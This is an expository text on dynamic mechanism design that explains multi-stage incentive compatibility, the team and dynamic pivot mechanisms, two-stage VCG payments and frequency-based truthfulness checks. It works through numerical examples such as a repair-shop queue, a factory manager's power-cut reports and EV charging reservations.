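Suppose a customer buys a service on each of two days. A full unit is worth 10 to her, and half a unit is worth 5. Other customers value the service half as much. A full unit costs 6 to supply and half a unit costs 2, so the efficient rule gives her a full unit each day and the others half a unit. The seller charges 8 for a full unit and 2 for half. He knows that customers' values never change, so he also charges a fine of 3 to anyone who reports different values on the two days.

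| Report on day 1 | Report on day 2 | Her gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| false | true | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | 7 |
| true | false | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 7 |
| false | false | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |

The bidder loses 2 if she lies on only one day but gains 2 if she lies on both. A seller who tests each day separately, assuming she is honest on the other, will find nothing wrong with his mechanism.

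In *On the Competition Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Liu and Psomas (2017) call a mechanism incentive compatible only if truth does at least as well as every plan that combines a lie now with lies later. If truth does at least as well only as the plans with a single lie followed by honesty, they call the mechanism "periodic incentive compatible". The seller's mechanism meets this weaker condition.

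Having several stages also rules out some lies. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, point out that a bidder has to report her current type before she learns her later ones, so she cannot tailor her lie to them. A designer can therefore get truthful reports under more decision rules than if bidders knew all their types at the start.

### Why truth is rarely a dominant strategy

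Even unrelated stages can lose dominant-strategy truthfulness when a mechanism runs them in sequence. Suppose a seller holds a second-price auction for one item today and another tomorrow. Anna values each item at 10, whether or not she gets the other, and Ben values each at 5. Ben plans to bid 5 today. Tomorrow he will bid 100 if Anna has won today, and zero if she hasn't. If Anna bids truthfully on both days, she gains 5 today and nothing tomorrow. She does better to bid zero today and truthfully tomorrow, which gains her 10 in total.

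Ben's plan is foolish, since it can leave him paying 10 for something worth 5 to him. But truthful bidding is dominant only if it is a best reply to every plan, including foolish ones, as with the jump bids in the ascending auction. Once rivals can react to earlier bids, almost any honest report can be made a mistake by some plan that punishes it. Hiding the bids doesn't help here, because Ben only needs to know who won.

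Truthful reporting can still be a dominant strategy if each bidder reports only once and learns nothing about the others beforehand, and Parkes mostly studies mechanisms of this type. The repair shop's customers know their values from the start, so it could use such a mechanism by asking for all the values in the first week and applying the VCG payments to the whole schedule. This doesn't work when bidders learn their values along the way. According to Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, efficient dynamic mechanisms are therefore generally not dominant-strategy truthful. They also depend on the probabilities with which types change, which the single-stage VCG mechanism can ignore.

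### Truth at every stage, whatever the others' current types

The usual substitute is a condition that Bergemann and Välimäki call *periodic ex post incentive compatibility*. Despite the similar name, it is much more demanding than the single-lie test of Liu and Psomas. Let $h_t$ be the record of all reports and decisions before period $t$, and $\delta$ the discount factor, 0.9 in the queue. The condition requires that for every bidder $i$, every period, every record and every set of current types,

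$$\theta_{i,t}\in\arg\max_{r}\Big\{v_i\big(g(r,\theta_{-i,t});\theta_{i,t}\big)-p_i(h_t,r,\theta_{-i,t})+\delta\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(h_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\big]\Big\}.$$

The first two terms are her gain this period if she reports $r$. $V_i$ is the most she can expect from the next period on if the others are truthful. Since this maximum is taken over all her later reports, truthful or not, the condition also covers lies that benefit her only in combination.

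The condition assumes that the other bidders report truthfully in this period and in all later ones, which excludes a rival like Ben, who punishes honest bids. They need not have been truthful in the past, because the condition has to hold after every record. A bidder has no reason to lie even if she knows the others' current types exactly. She does not know anyone's future types, including her own, and has to average over them with the right probabilities.

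In the two-stage model, this means that reporting the true type distribution today must be a bidder's best choice on average over tomorrow's types, whatever distributions the others have. Tomorrow, reporting the true type must be the bidder's best choice whatever the others' types turn out to be.

The condition is called "periodic" because a bidder may later regret an honest report. Suppose a seller can hand over an item today or tomorrow, but only once. The item is worth 50 to Ben. To Anna it will turn out to be worth 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Giving it to her now yields 80 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting until her value is known yields $0.9\times(0.8\times100+0.2\times50)=81$, so waiting is efficient. If her value turns out to be 100, Anna will wish she had exaggerated her chances and got the item at once. The condition permits this regret because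 nobody could have known her value when she made her report.

### The dynamic revelation principle

Myerson's 1986 extension of the revelation principle matters because checking every possible multi-stage mechanism would be hopeless. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) works out how far the extension applies. It covers mechanisms in which bidders only report and the organiser takes all the decisions. For any equilibrium of any such mechanism, whatever messages it uses, some direct mechanism has the same outcomes. In that direct mechanism, bidders report at each stage what they have newly learned, and every bidder who has been truthful so far finds it best to be truthful again.

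Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof builds on work by Françoise Forges, also from 1986. They first give each bidder a personal agent, to whom she reports her types and who plays her old strategy for her. Since she controls the agent, she may as well tell it the truth. They then merge all the agents with the organiser, so the bidder can still choose what to report, but not how the agent acts on it. This leaves her fewer ways to deviate, so truth remains a best reply.

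The principle does not require a bidder who has already lied to report truthfully afterward. Her agent is now playing for the false type she reported, and she may need to lie again to get what she wants from it. The customer in the table is in this position on day 2, because once she has understated her value, she would be fined for reporting it truthfully.

Forges's result is about Nash equilibrium, which puts few limits on what people do after something unexpected happens. Economists usually prefer stricter concepts for games with several stages. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that under one of these, sequential equilibrium, the revelation principle can fail when participants both have private information and take actions of their own. The organiser may then need to promise a participant in advance that he will ignore her later reports, and a direct mechanism has no message for making that promise.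 When participants take no actions of their own, the principle holds and the stricter concepts allow the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium. Their proofs cover finitely many types and periods, while much of the literature uses continuous types.

Parkes found another problem, which arises when bidders can send messages only while they are present. For example, a seller has one item, worth 1 to a buyer who will leave after either the first or the second period. The seller charges 3 in the first period and refunds 2.01 to a buyer who sends another message in the second. A buyer who stays pays a net 0.99, and one who is about to leave doesn't buy. A direct mechanism asks for the departure time once, on arrival. If it charges 0.99 to buyers who say they will stay, those who are about to leave will also claim they are staying. Parkes solves this by requiring an empty "heartbeat" message in every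 period until the reported departure.

Like its single-stage version, the multi-stage revelation principle covers only one chosen equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that for the principle to hold in every environment, or even just in those with private values and independent types, the organiser must assume that participants play her favourite equilibrium. If she knows only that the type distribution lies in some set, she must also assume her favourite distribution from that set.

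### When liars go back to telling the truth

Often the principle can be strengthened to cover bidders who have lied. The main requirement is that types are *Markov*, meaning that the probabilities of tomorrow's type depend on today's type and on the decisions taken, but not on earlier types. Yoon shows what this does with two periods. Let $U_2(r_2,\theta_2;r_1)$ be a bidder's gain in the second period if her type is $\theta_2$, she reports $r_2$, and she reported $r_1$ in the first period. Truth is best in the second period if

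$$U_2(\theta_2,\theta_2;r_1)\ge U_2(r_2,\theta_2;r_1)\quad\text{for all }\theta_2,\ r_2\text{ and }r_1.$$

Given a bidder's record and present type, her true first-period type does not affect her later payoff. A bidder who lied earlier therefore faces the same choice as an honest bidder with the same record and present type, so if truth is best for the honest bidder, it is also best for the one who lied. *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2024) uses this argument for a series of auctions in which buyers draw new values every round.

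The single-lie test only works if an honest bidder could be in the same position as one who has already lied. In the table, no honest customer ever reports a low value on day 1 and has a high one on day 2, so the seller can fine a customer for truthfully reporting a high value after a low one without breaking any promise to honest customers. If values sometimes rose overnight, an honest customer whose value rose would be fined for saying so. She would hide the increase, and the single-lie test would expose the problem.

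If telling the truth is best after every record, including records that contain lies, checking single lies is enough. In a plan with several lies, truth is at least as good as the last lie, so the bidder can replace that lie without losing anything. She can then replace the lie before it in the same way, and continue until she has a fully honest plan that does at least as well as the original. With infinitely many periods, the argument also needs discounting, so that lies in the distant future hardly matter. Pavan, Segal and Toikka concentrate on Markov settings so that they can use this argument.

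The factory manager from the two-stage example fits the pattern if the firm deals with the operator only once. On the day itself, his gain depends on what the power cut costs and on what he said the day before, but not on the true probability $p$ of a quiet day. If the payments make managers who reported $p$ honestly also report either cost truthfully, they do the same for a manager who exaggerated $p$, provided he didn't claim that a quiet day was certain, so the operator only has to guard against lies about $p$.

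If the same $p$ applies every day and the operator compares the firm's reports with it, a manager who exaggerated on the first day may have to misreport costs later to make the record fit. One response is to let participants report their whole history again in every period, so that they can confess to earlier lies, and to require honesty even from those who have lied. Sugaya and Wolitzky trace this approach to Robert Townsend's work in 1988. They show that it makes no new outcomes possible, although it does make incentives easier to check.

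## Payments that make each bidder's gain equal the gain to all

The factory manager exaggerates because the firm earns 40 on every quiet-day call, while only the operator pays for spot power on busy days. In a single-stage mechanism, Groves payments remove such motives by paying each bidder an amount equal to the others' reported welfare, on top of her own value. This also works over several stages if the organiser makes these payments in every period.

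### The team mechanism

Let $a_t$ be the decision in period $t$ and $c(a_t)$ its cost. In that period, bidder $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a_t;\hat\theta_{j,t})-c(a_t),$$

which is the others' reported value minus the cost of the decision. If the amount is negative, she pays it. Athey and Segal (2007), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, call this the *team mechanism*.

In the earlier example, a seller can hand over an item today or tomorrow. The item is worth 50 to Ben. To Anna, it is worth 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Waiting until Anna knows its value to her is efficient and yields 81 on average. Under the team mechanism, she gets the item or, if it goes to Ben, a payment of 50, so she can expect 81 if she is honest. If she claims today that the item is sure to be worth 100 to her, she gets it at once and can expect only 80. If she waits, finds that the item is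 worthless to her and still claims a value of 100, she gets the worthless item instead of the payment of 50.

The general proof has four steps.

1. If the other bidders are truthful, the payment to bidder $i$ equals their true value minus the cost. This step needs their truthfulness. It also needs private values, because otherwise her lie could distort the figure for another bidder's value without changing any decision.
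2. Adding her own value, her gain in each period is $\sum_j v_j(a_t;\theta_{j,t})-c(a_t)$, the true social welfare, whatever she has reported. Her expected gain over all periods is therefore the expected discounted welfare from the decisions that her reports lead to.
3. Suppose she follows some plan of lying. The resulting decisions depend only on what the bidders have learned by the time of each decision. An organiser with true reports would know all of this too, and could take the same decisions by distorting the reports in the same way.
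4. The decision rule is optimal, so it yields at least as much expected welfare as any such plan. If she is honest, the organiser follows this rule, so no plan of lies can give her more. This step needs an optimal decision rule and correct probabilities.

The argument applies from any period onward, because earlier payments no longer affect a bidder's choice and an optimal plan remains optimal for the periods that are left. With Markov types, it also covers a bidder who has lied before, since the organiser's rule is optimal for the current types regardless of how those types arose. It still holds if she knows the others' current types, because the organiser also has them when making the decision. The mechanism is therefore truthful at every stage in the periodic ex post sense.

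A bidder can still regret an honest report once she learns her later types. Athey and Segal note that this cannot happen if past decisions affect neither later types nor later values, because the organiser can then take the best decision for each period without using the probabilities.

The organiser can calculate the payments without knowing how the bidders value each decision. Athey and Segal suggest asking each bidder how much she actually gained in a period and paying her the total gains that the others report. The decision rule requires more information, because it depends on the probabilities. If bidders hold different beliefs about these, a rule must take their beliefs into account to be efficient.

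The main drawback of the team mechanism is its cost to the organiser, who pays out $n-1$ times the total welfare when there are $n$ bidders and no production costs. In the example, the seller gives the item away and pays the two bidders another 81 on average. The main result of *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013), the final version of the paper, is a further construction that balances the budget.

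### The dynamic pivot mechanism

The organiser can recover money by charging each bidder an amount she cannot influence. As in the single-stage VCG mechanism, the natural choice is the welfare the others could have had without her. Bergemann and Välimäki spread this charge over the periods so that, from any period on, a bidder's expected gain equals what she adds to welfare.

Let $W(\theta_t)$ be the highest expected discounted welfare from period $t$ on, and $W_{-i}(\theta_t)$ the highest that everyone except $i$ could achieve without her. Both are net of the organiser's costs. To keep the formula short, suppose the costs are zero. If $a_t$ is the efficient decision, bidder $i$ pays

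$$p_i(\theta_t)=W_{-i}(\theta_t)-\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a_t;\theta_{j,t})+\delta\,\mathbb E\big[W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})\mid a_t\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the most the others could get if she were absent from now on. The bracket is what they get this period with her present, plus the most they could get if she left before the next period. The difference is the harm that this period's decision does to them. If she stays and causes more harm later, she pays for it then.

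In the queue for the repair shop, Anna's repair is worth 10, Ben's 8 and Carla's 5, and the discount factor is 0.9 per week. Without Anna, the other two would get $8+0.9\times5=12.5$. If the shop serves her this week, they get the same 12.5 a week later, which is worth 11.25 today. Anna pays the difference, 1.25. A second-price auction would charge her Ben's full 8, even though he only waits a week. In the second week, Ben pays $5-0.9\times5=0.5$ for delaying Carla, who then pays nothing.

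Strategic bidders reached the same prices in the weekly auctions, but now honest bids produce them. Anna gains 8.75 by bidding honestly. If she understates her value for a week and lets Ben go first, she pays 0.5 in the second week and gains $0.9\times9.5=8.55$. If she waits until the end, she gains 8.1.

The mechanism also works where the weekly auctions failed. In those auctions, Anna had a new repair worth 10 every week and Ben had a single repair worth 8, and she preferred to let him win once rather than pay 8 every week. The pivot charge for delaying him by a week is only $8-0.9\times8=0.8$. Outbidding him every week therefore leaves her $9.2$ a week, or 92 in total, which is more than the 90 she gets by letting him go first.

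A bidder may have to pay before anyone knows who will get the item. In the example where the seller waits until tomorrow, the seller would give Ben the item today if Anna were absent, for a value of 50. Waiting reduces this to 45, so Anna pays 5 today. If she gets the item tomorrow, she pays another 50. Without Ben, the seller would give Anna the item today, for an average value of 80, and waiting reduces this to 72. So Ben pays 8 today for a one-in-five chance of getting the item tomorrow at no further charge. His expected gain is $0.9\times0.2\times50-8=1$, which equals what his presence adds to welfare.

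To see that truth is a best reply, suppose bidder $i$ will be honest from the next period on, so that her later gain is $W(\theta_{t+1})-W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})$. If her present report leads to decision $a$, her total gain is

$$\sum_j v_j(a;\theta_{j,t})+\delta\,\mathbb E\big[W(\theta_{t+1})\mid a\big]-W_{-i}(\theta_t).$$

The two terms containing $W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})$ cancel. The last term does not depend on her report. The rest is the welfare from taking decision $a$ now and the best decisions afterwards, which the organiser maximises when her report is true. The argument holds after every record of reports and decisions, so ruling out single lies also rules out combinations of them.

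Anna's report cannot affect $W_{-i}(\theta_t)$ because Bergemann and Välimäki assume that types develop independently. If her report helped to predict Ben's future values, she might be able to lower this term by lying. The team mechanism has no such term and also works when types are related.

### Participation, timing and uniqueness

An honest bidder's expected gain from any period $t$ on is $W(\theta_t)-W_{-i}(\theta_t)$. Bergemann and Välimäki let bidders quit for good after any record. The organiser then does what is best for those who remain. They prove that no honest bidder can gain by quitting, however impatient she is.

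This does not mean that she gains in every period. Suppose an organiser leases out a licence each year. It is worth 50 a year to Ben. To Anna it is worth either 100 a year, with probability 0.4, or nothing, and she can find out only by holding it for a year. Leasing it to Ben for ever yields 500. Letting Anna try it first yields

$$40+0.9\times(0.4\times1000+0.6\times500)=670,$$

so the trial is efficient. Anna pays 50 for a year that is worth 40 to her on average. She accepts this because, if the licence turns out to be worth 100, she can keep it at the same price. Her expected gain over all years is 170.

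With two bidders, the price is the rival's expected value for the year. With three, it can be higher than either rival's expected value. If Carla is in the same position as Anna, Carla and Ben could achieve 670 without Anna. When the organiser breaks the tie in Anna's favour, they have to wait a year, which reduces that value by a tenth. Anna therefore pays 67, although neither rival expects more than 50 from the coming year. The price is higher because it includes the value of being able to try Carla and switch to Ben if the trial fails.

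The organiser can postpone a charge and add interest without changing a bidder's incentives, so Yoon's uniqueness theorem applies only to the total present value of the bidder's payments. That total must equal an amount that depends only on the others' types, minus the welfare the others get.

Bergemann and Välimäki also fix the timing of payments with a condition they call *efficient exit*, which requires that a bidder who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. They assume that the possible types include bidders who want one particular decision now, at any given value, and nothing afterwards. The dynamic pivot mechanism is then the only efficient mechanism that is periodic ex post truthful, keeps honest bidders willing to take part after every record, and satisfies efficient exit.

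The organiser must charge each bidder exactly what the others lose from her decision at every date, because some bidders may be short-lived. If the organiser charged too little now and made up for it later, a short-lived bidder could get her decision for less than the others lose from it, and then leave. If the organiser charged too much now, it would have to charge too little at some later date, and a short-lived bidder could exploit that then.

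Bergemann and Välimäki also point out that the organiser only needs to commit to the current period's payments, because the efficient plan stays optimal as time passes and the organiser has no reason to abandon it. A seller who wants to maximise revenue, by contrast, generally has to commit to future terms.

### Two-stage VCG payments

Ieong and colleagues derive payments for the two-stage model by working backwards. After the operator makes the first decision, only one decision is left and every bidder knows her type. This is a single-stage problem, so any Groves payment makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy in the second stage. In the first stage, the operator charges each bidder the full cost of the first decision, plus or minus an amount the bidder cannot influence. Each bidder then compares possible first decisions by the expected welfare they produce, just as the operator does.

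Singhal and colleagues choose the remaining amounts so that no honest bidder loses on average. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two decisions, and $x_{-i}$ and $y_{-i}$ those the operator would have taken without bidder $i$. Write $c_1$ for the cost of the first decision and $C_2$ for all costs in the second stage, including the bidders' own. Bidder $i$ receives

$$t^1_i=c_1(x_{-i})-c_1(x)$$

in the first stage and

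$$t^2_i=c_i(x,y;\hat\theta_i)-C_2(x,y;\hat\theta)+C_2(x_{-i},y_{-i};\hat\theta_{-i})$$

in the second. The first payment is what her presence saves in the first stage. The second refunds her reported cost and adds what her presence saves in the second stage, or subtracts what it costs.

Without the factory, the operator would book the slow plant for 60 and face no further costs. If the manager reports a $p$ above 0.6, the operator does not book the plant and pays the firm the 60 she has saved. The next day, if the cut costs 20, she calls on the factory. The second payment is then $20-20+0=0$, so the firm keeps the 60. If the cut costs 200, she buys spot power for 120 and the firm pays her that amount, so over the two days it pays a net 60. If the manager reports a $p$ below 0.6, the operator books the plant and no money changes hands between her and the firm.

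The firm received the same 60 per call under the fixed payment that led every manager to exaggerate. The new element is the charge of 60 on busy days. With it, the firm's expected gain from keeping the operator from booking is

$$p(60-20)-(1-p)\,60=100p-60,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.6, exactly when not booking is efficient. If $p$ is 0.5 and the manager claims 0.8, the firm loses 10 on average, and so does society.

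### What a lone liar loses

This equality is not a coincidence. In all the mechanisms so far, if the others are truthful, a bidder's expected gain is expected welfare minus an amount that her reports cannot change. When she lies, the second part stays the same, so her loss equals the loss in welfare:

$$U_i(\text{truth})-U_i(\text{lie})=W(\text{truth})-W(\text{lie}).$$

The table shows this for the lies in the factory example. The first two rows are averages. In the other three, the operator has already decided not to book the plant.

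| Truth | Report | Firm's gain if honest | Firm's gain if it lies | Firm's loss and welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$ | 0.8 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| $p=0.8$ | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| cut costs 20 | 119 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| cut costs 20 | 200 | 40 | −60 | 100 |
| cut costs 200 | 20 | −60 | −140 | 80 |

The same rule holds for combinations of lies. If $p$ is 0.8 and the manager reports it truthfully but then claims a cost of 200 every day, the firm pays 60 a day instead of gaining 20 on average. The firm's loss of 80 a day equals the loss in welfare. In the queue, letting Ben go first leaves Anna 0.2 worse off and reduces welfare by the same amount, from 21.25 to 21.05.

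Because of this equality, the incentive to be honest grows with the harm a lie would do. A bidder loses nothing by a lie that changes no decision, so truth, though never worse than a lie, need not be strictly better. If $p$ is 0.59, a manager who reports 0.7 without making a forecast costs the firm only 1.

### Losses on single days

The firm can lose money on a given day even if the manager is honest. With $p=0.8$, it gains 20 on average, but on one day in five it pays 60 and gets nothing. Singhal and colleagues therefore prove voluntary participation only in expectation, at the time of the first report.

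The order of the payments matters here too. Under their rule, the firm gets 60 in advance and owes 120 on a busy day, when it would rather leave than pay. The dynamic pivot formula, with the operator's costs included, gives the same totals in a different order. In the first stage, not booking the plant raises the bill the operator would expect without the factory from 60 to 120, so the firm pays the 60 difference. In the second stage, it receives 120 if called and nothing otherwise. If the manager then sees that a cut would cost 200, the firm owes nothing more and has no reason to leave. It still loses 60 over the two days, but it paid that in the first stage, when it expected to gain from taking part.

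### Why the first stage is not dominant-strategy truthful

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in the second stage, but in the first it is a best reply only if the other bidders report truthfully in both stages. Ieong and colleagues attribute this difference to bidders whose two reports are inconsistent with each other.

Suppose a bridge costs 100 to build today and 200 tomorrow, and is worth 20 to Anna. Ben reports today that it will be worth 300 to him with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, but he plans to report 300 tomorrow whatever its actual value to him. If Anna reports honestly, building today appears to yield $20+30-100=-50$, while waiting appears to yield $0.1\times(320-200)=12$. The organiser therefore waits, and tomorrow Ben reports 300, so the organiser builds the bridge for 200.

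If Anna knows what Ben is planning, she does better to claim today that the bridge is worth 100 to her. Building at once then appears to yield 30 and waiting only 20, so the organiser builds today for 100. Her lie saves 100, which she gains because her payment reflects the cost of the bridge. In a single stage, the others' lies could not make it profitable for Anna to lie, because the organiser would maximise the same sum of reports that determines her gain. Here the organiser plans using Ben's first report, while Anna's payment depends on his second.

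Changing the payments does not always solve the problem. Ieong and colleagues construct a two-bidder case of this kind in which no welfare-maximising mechanism can make truthful bidding a dominant strategy in both stages without sometimes paying bidders or making honest ones expect a loss.

### A simulated electricity market

Singhal and colleagues tested their payments in a simulated market with five wind or solar producers, each expected to deliver 20 megawatt-hours towards a demand of 100, but with different levels of uncertainty. Each producer earned most, on average, by reporting its true variance, as the theorem predicts. The mechanism left out the producer with the most uncertain output and bought 19 megawatt-hours of reliable power instead. Other things being equal, it paid less to producers with more uncertain output.

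The average system cost was 416 euros. For comparison, Singhal and colleagues simulated a market in which the operator knows only the average outputs and assumes the same variance for every producer. That market cost 471 euros when the assumed variance was too low for most producers and 1,162 euros when it was too high. The gain from asking producers about their uncertainty therefore depends heavily on how well the operator could have guessed it. The simulation cannot show whether real producers would report honestly, because in it only one producer changes its report while the rest are truthful.

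Singhal and colleagues name two limitations. Producers who collude may gain by lying, and the operator has to solve the planning problem again for each producer, leaving that producer out, to calculate the payments.

### When only the second stage is truthful

Some two-stage mechanisms guarantee much less than these. Su, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, study a charging station where drivers reserve sessions a day ahead and can exchange them the next day, once they know their plans. They call a mechanism incentive compatible if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the second period, taking the reservations and the prices paid for them as given, so their definition does not require honest bids the day before.

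The difference matters when the station runs a VCG auction on the second day and treats each reservation as its holder's property. In one of their examples, a driver who paid 2 to reserve the only session now values it at 7, and a second driver arrives who values it at 10. The auction gives the session to the second driver, charges him 7, and pays the first driver 10 for giving it up. Drivers bid truthfully on the second day and the session goes to the one who values it most, but the station loses 1 overall, since it collects 9 across the two days and pays out 10.

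But someone with no car to charge could make the same profit of 8 by reserving the session for 2 and then receiving 10 for it. Drivers therefore have a reason, the day before, to overstate their need for a session. Because of the danger of such speculation, Su and colleagues consider a rule against net payments to drivers.

They eventually recommend posted prices for the second day. A driver can keep her reservation at no extra charge, or return it for a full refund and choose another session at the posted price. Truth-telling remains a dominant strategy on the second day, but the outcome is not always efficient. For a simple version in which the new session costs the same as the old reservation, they prove that the welfare loss is at most the loss from leaving all reservations as they are, plus the current value of the reservations now worth less than their holders paid. For the first day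 they propose a VCG auction, which is approximately truthful if drivers' values hardly change overnight.

### Bidders who come and go

In 2003, before these mechanisms appeared, Parkes and Singh connected VCG payments with *Markov decision processes* in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the decision taken determine the probabilities of the next state. Their bidders come and go over time, like customers who want to use the WiFi in a coffee house, and can lie about when they arrive and leave.

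Suppose a shop has one item. Anna is there for two hours and values it at 60. With probability one half, another buyer who values it at 100 will come in the second hour. The best plan is to wait, which gives an expected value of $0.5\times100+0.5\times60=80$. Without Anna, the expected value would be 50, so she adds 30.

Parkes and Singh describe two ways of giving her this amount. The *delayed VCG mechanism* calculates Anna's payment at the end by comparing what happened with what would have happened without her. She gets the item for free if nobody else comes, and otherwise gets nothing, so she gains 60 or zero. The *online VCG mechanism* calculates her expected contribution when she arrives, and her payment as soon as the shop has decided whether she gets the item. She then pays 30 if she gets it and receives 30 if she doesn't. The shop bears the risk, because an honest Anna gains 30 either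 way.

Both mechanisms are Bayesian truthful. The plan relies on a known distribution of future bidders and may no longer be optimal if these bidders lie. Honest bidders are willing to take part as long as a newcomer never lowers expected total welfare. This condition can fail, as in Parkes and Singh's example of a robot that arrives and gets in the way of the others. The organiser does not lose money on average as long as newcomers never benefit the other bidders. Bergemann and Välimäki later added arrivals and departures to their model by giving an absent bidder an inactive type, for which every decision has zero value.

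The organiser must also be able to postpone a decision. If the shop has to serve or refuse each customer on arrival, it gives Anna the item at once, because 60 for certain is better than an even chance of 100. Under the delayed VCG mechanism, her expected gain is $60-50=10$. If she hides until the second hour, the shop can compare her with the other buyer, and her expected gain rises to 30. Her lie raises her expected gain by 20, and it raises expected welfare by the same amount, from 60 to 80.

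## Testing reports against their declared probabilities in repeated markets

Under the two-stage VCG payments, Anna may have a reason to lie about the bridge if Ben's two reports contradict each other. He says today that the bridge has a one in ten chance of being worth 300 to him, and tomorrow he claims that it is worth 300. One such claim doesn't prove that he misreported, because a truthful bidder would make it one time in ten. But in a market that runs every day, the organiser can compare Ben's daily claims with the probabilities he declared. Satchidanandan and Dahleh use this comparison to weaken the assumptions each bidder has to make about the others.

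Each bidder declares a type distribution $\hat q_i$ once, before the first day, and then reports a type $\hat\theta_i(l)$ on each day $l$. Her true types are independent from day to day, but her reports may depend on everything she has seen.

### A VCG payment and a daily adjustment

Let $W^*(\hat q)$ be the highest expected welfare per day if the declared distributions are true, and $W^*(\hat q_{-i})$ the highest without bidder $i$. As before, $x$ is the first decision and $y$ the recourse action. Each day, bidder $i$ first pays the VCG payment for the declared distributions,

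$$p^F_i=W^*(\hat q_{-i})-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\hat q}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x,y;\theta_j)-c(x,y)\Big].$$

At the end of the day she also pays an adjustment, which charges her the value she has just reported and refunds the value she was expected to report:

$$p^S_i(l)=v_i\big(x,y;\hat\theta_i(l)\big)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\hat q}\big[v_i(x,y;\theta_i)\big]+\text{any fine}.$$

In the factory example, the slow plant costs 60, spot power costs 120, and a power cut costs the firm 20 on quiet days and 200 on busy ones. Suppose the probability $p$ of a quiet day is 0.8 and the manager reports it truthfully. Without the factory, the operator would spend 60 a day. With it, she expects to spend $0.2\times120=24$ on spot power, so the firm receives the difference of 36 every day. The firm's expected value is $-0.8\times20=-16$. On a quiet day it reports a value of −20, which is 4 below that expectation,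 so it receives another 4. On a busy day the operator doesn't cut its power, so its value is zero, which is 16 above the expectation, and it pays 16. The firm therefore gains $36+4-20=20$ on quiet days and $36-16=20$ on busy ones.

Under the two-stage VCG payments, the same firm gained 20 on average but lost 60 on one day in five. The adjustment transfers this risk to the operator. In general, an honest bidder who isn't fined gains exactly $W^*(\hat q)-W^*(\hat q_{-i})$ every day, regardless of her type and the others' reports that day.

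Without checks, this insurance would be easy to abuse. If a cut could also cost 119, the manager could report 119 on a quiet day. The operator would still call on the factory, because spot power costs 120, and the firm would receive 99 more than for an honest report. He could also lie about the probabilities. If he declared that every day would be quiet and then reported honestly each day, the firm would gain 40 a day instead of 20.

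### The frequency check

On day $l$, the organiser counts how often each bidder has reported each type $t$ so far. She fines bidder $i$ if, for any type, the observed share differs from the declared probability by a tolerance $r(l)$ or more:

$$\left|\frac{\text{days on which }i\text{ reported }t}{l}-\hat q_i(t)\right|\ge r(l).$$

The manager who declares $p=1$ now has to report a cost of 20 even on busy days, when the firm will lose 180 more than he reports. The table shows how the check affects lies about $p$ when its true value is 0.8. The second column gives the results if his daily reports are honest, and the last two give the results if he adjusts them as cheaply as possible to pass the check in the long run.

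| Declared $p$ | Firm's gain with no check | Daily lies needed to pass | Firm's gain with the check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | claims 3 in 8 quiet days are busy | 0 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 10 | claims 1 in 8 quiet days is busy | 10 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | none | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 30 | claims half the busy days are quiet | 12 | 48 |
| 1 | 40 | claims every busy day is quiet | 4 | 56 |

With the check, honesty is the manager's best choice, and every lie costs the firm as much as it costs society.

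### The independence check

A bidder who can predict the others' reports can misreport and still pass the frequency check. Suppose the operator needs either a mill or a bakery to cut one unit every day. A cut costs the mill 20 or 60 and the bakery 10 or 100, each with probability one half. The efficient rule selects the bakery when the bakery's cost is 10 and the mill otherwise.

Suppose the bakery's manager alternates between reporting 100 and 10. The mill's manager notices the pattern and reports 60 on the days when the operator is going to call on the mill and 20 on the other days. Each number appears half the time, as declared, but the adjustment always compensates the mill for a cost of 60, even though the average cost is 40. The mill gains an extra 10 a day on average, without changing any decision.

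The organiser therefore also compares each bidder's reports with everyone else's. For every type $t$ of bidder $i$ and every combination $s$ of the others' types, she fines bidder $i$ if

$$\left|\frac{\text{days with }t\text{ and }s\text{ together}}{l}-\hat q_i(t)\,\frac{\text{days with }s}{l}\right|\ge r(l).$$

The mill reports 60 and the bakery reports 100 on half of all days, but if their reports were independent, this would happen on only a quarter of days. If the mill reports honestly, the bakery's pattern passes both checks, so the mechanism has to give the mill a reason to report honestly even when its rival follows such a pattern.

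As long as everyone passes both checks, the daily adjustment averages zero in the long run. It protects bidders from risk, while the checks and the VCG payment give them the incentive to report honestly.

### How much bad luck to allow

Honest reports also stray from their probabilities. On day $l$ the typical gap between an observed share and its probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt l$. If the tolerance shrank at this rate, honest bidders would keep failing the check at a roughly constant rate for ever. If it stopped shrinking, bidders could keep lying within the margin that remained. Satchidanandan and Dahleh let it go to zero slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt l$, by requiring, for some $g>0$,

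$$r(l)\ge\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\,l^{1+g}\big)}{2l}}.$$

A standard inequality for sums of random variables bounds the probability that an honest bidder fails a given comparison on day $l$ by $2e^{-2l\,r(l)^2}$, which is at most $1/l^{1+g}$. The sum of these probabilities over all days is finite, so with probability one an honest bidder fails only finitely many times.

With $g=0.1$, the smallest permitted tolerance is about 17 percentage points after 100 days, 10 points after a year and 2.3 points after 10,000 days (more than 27 years).

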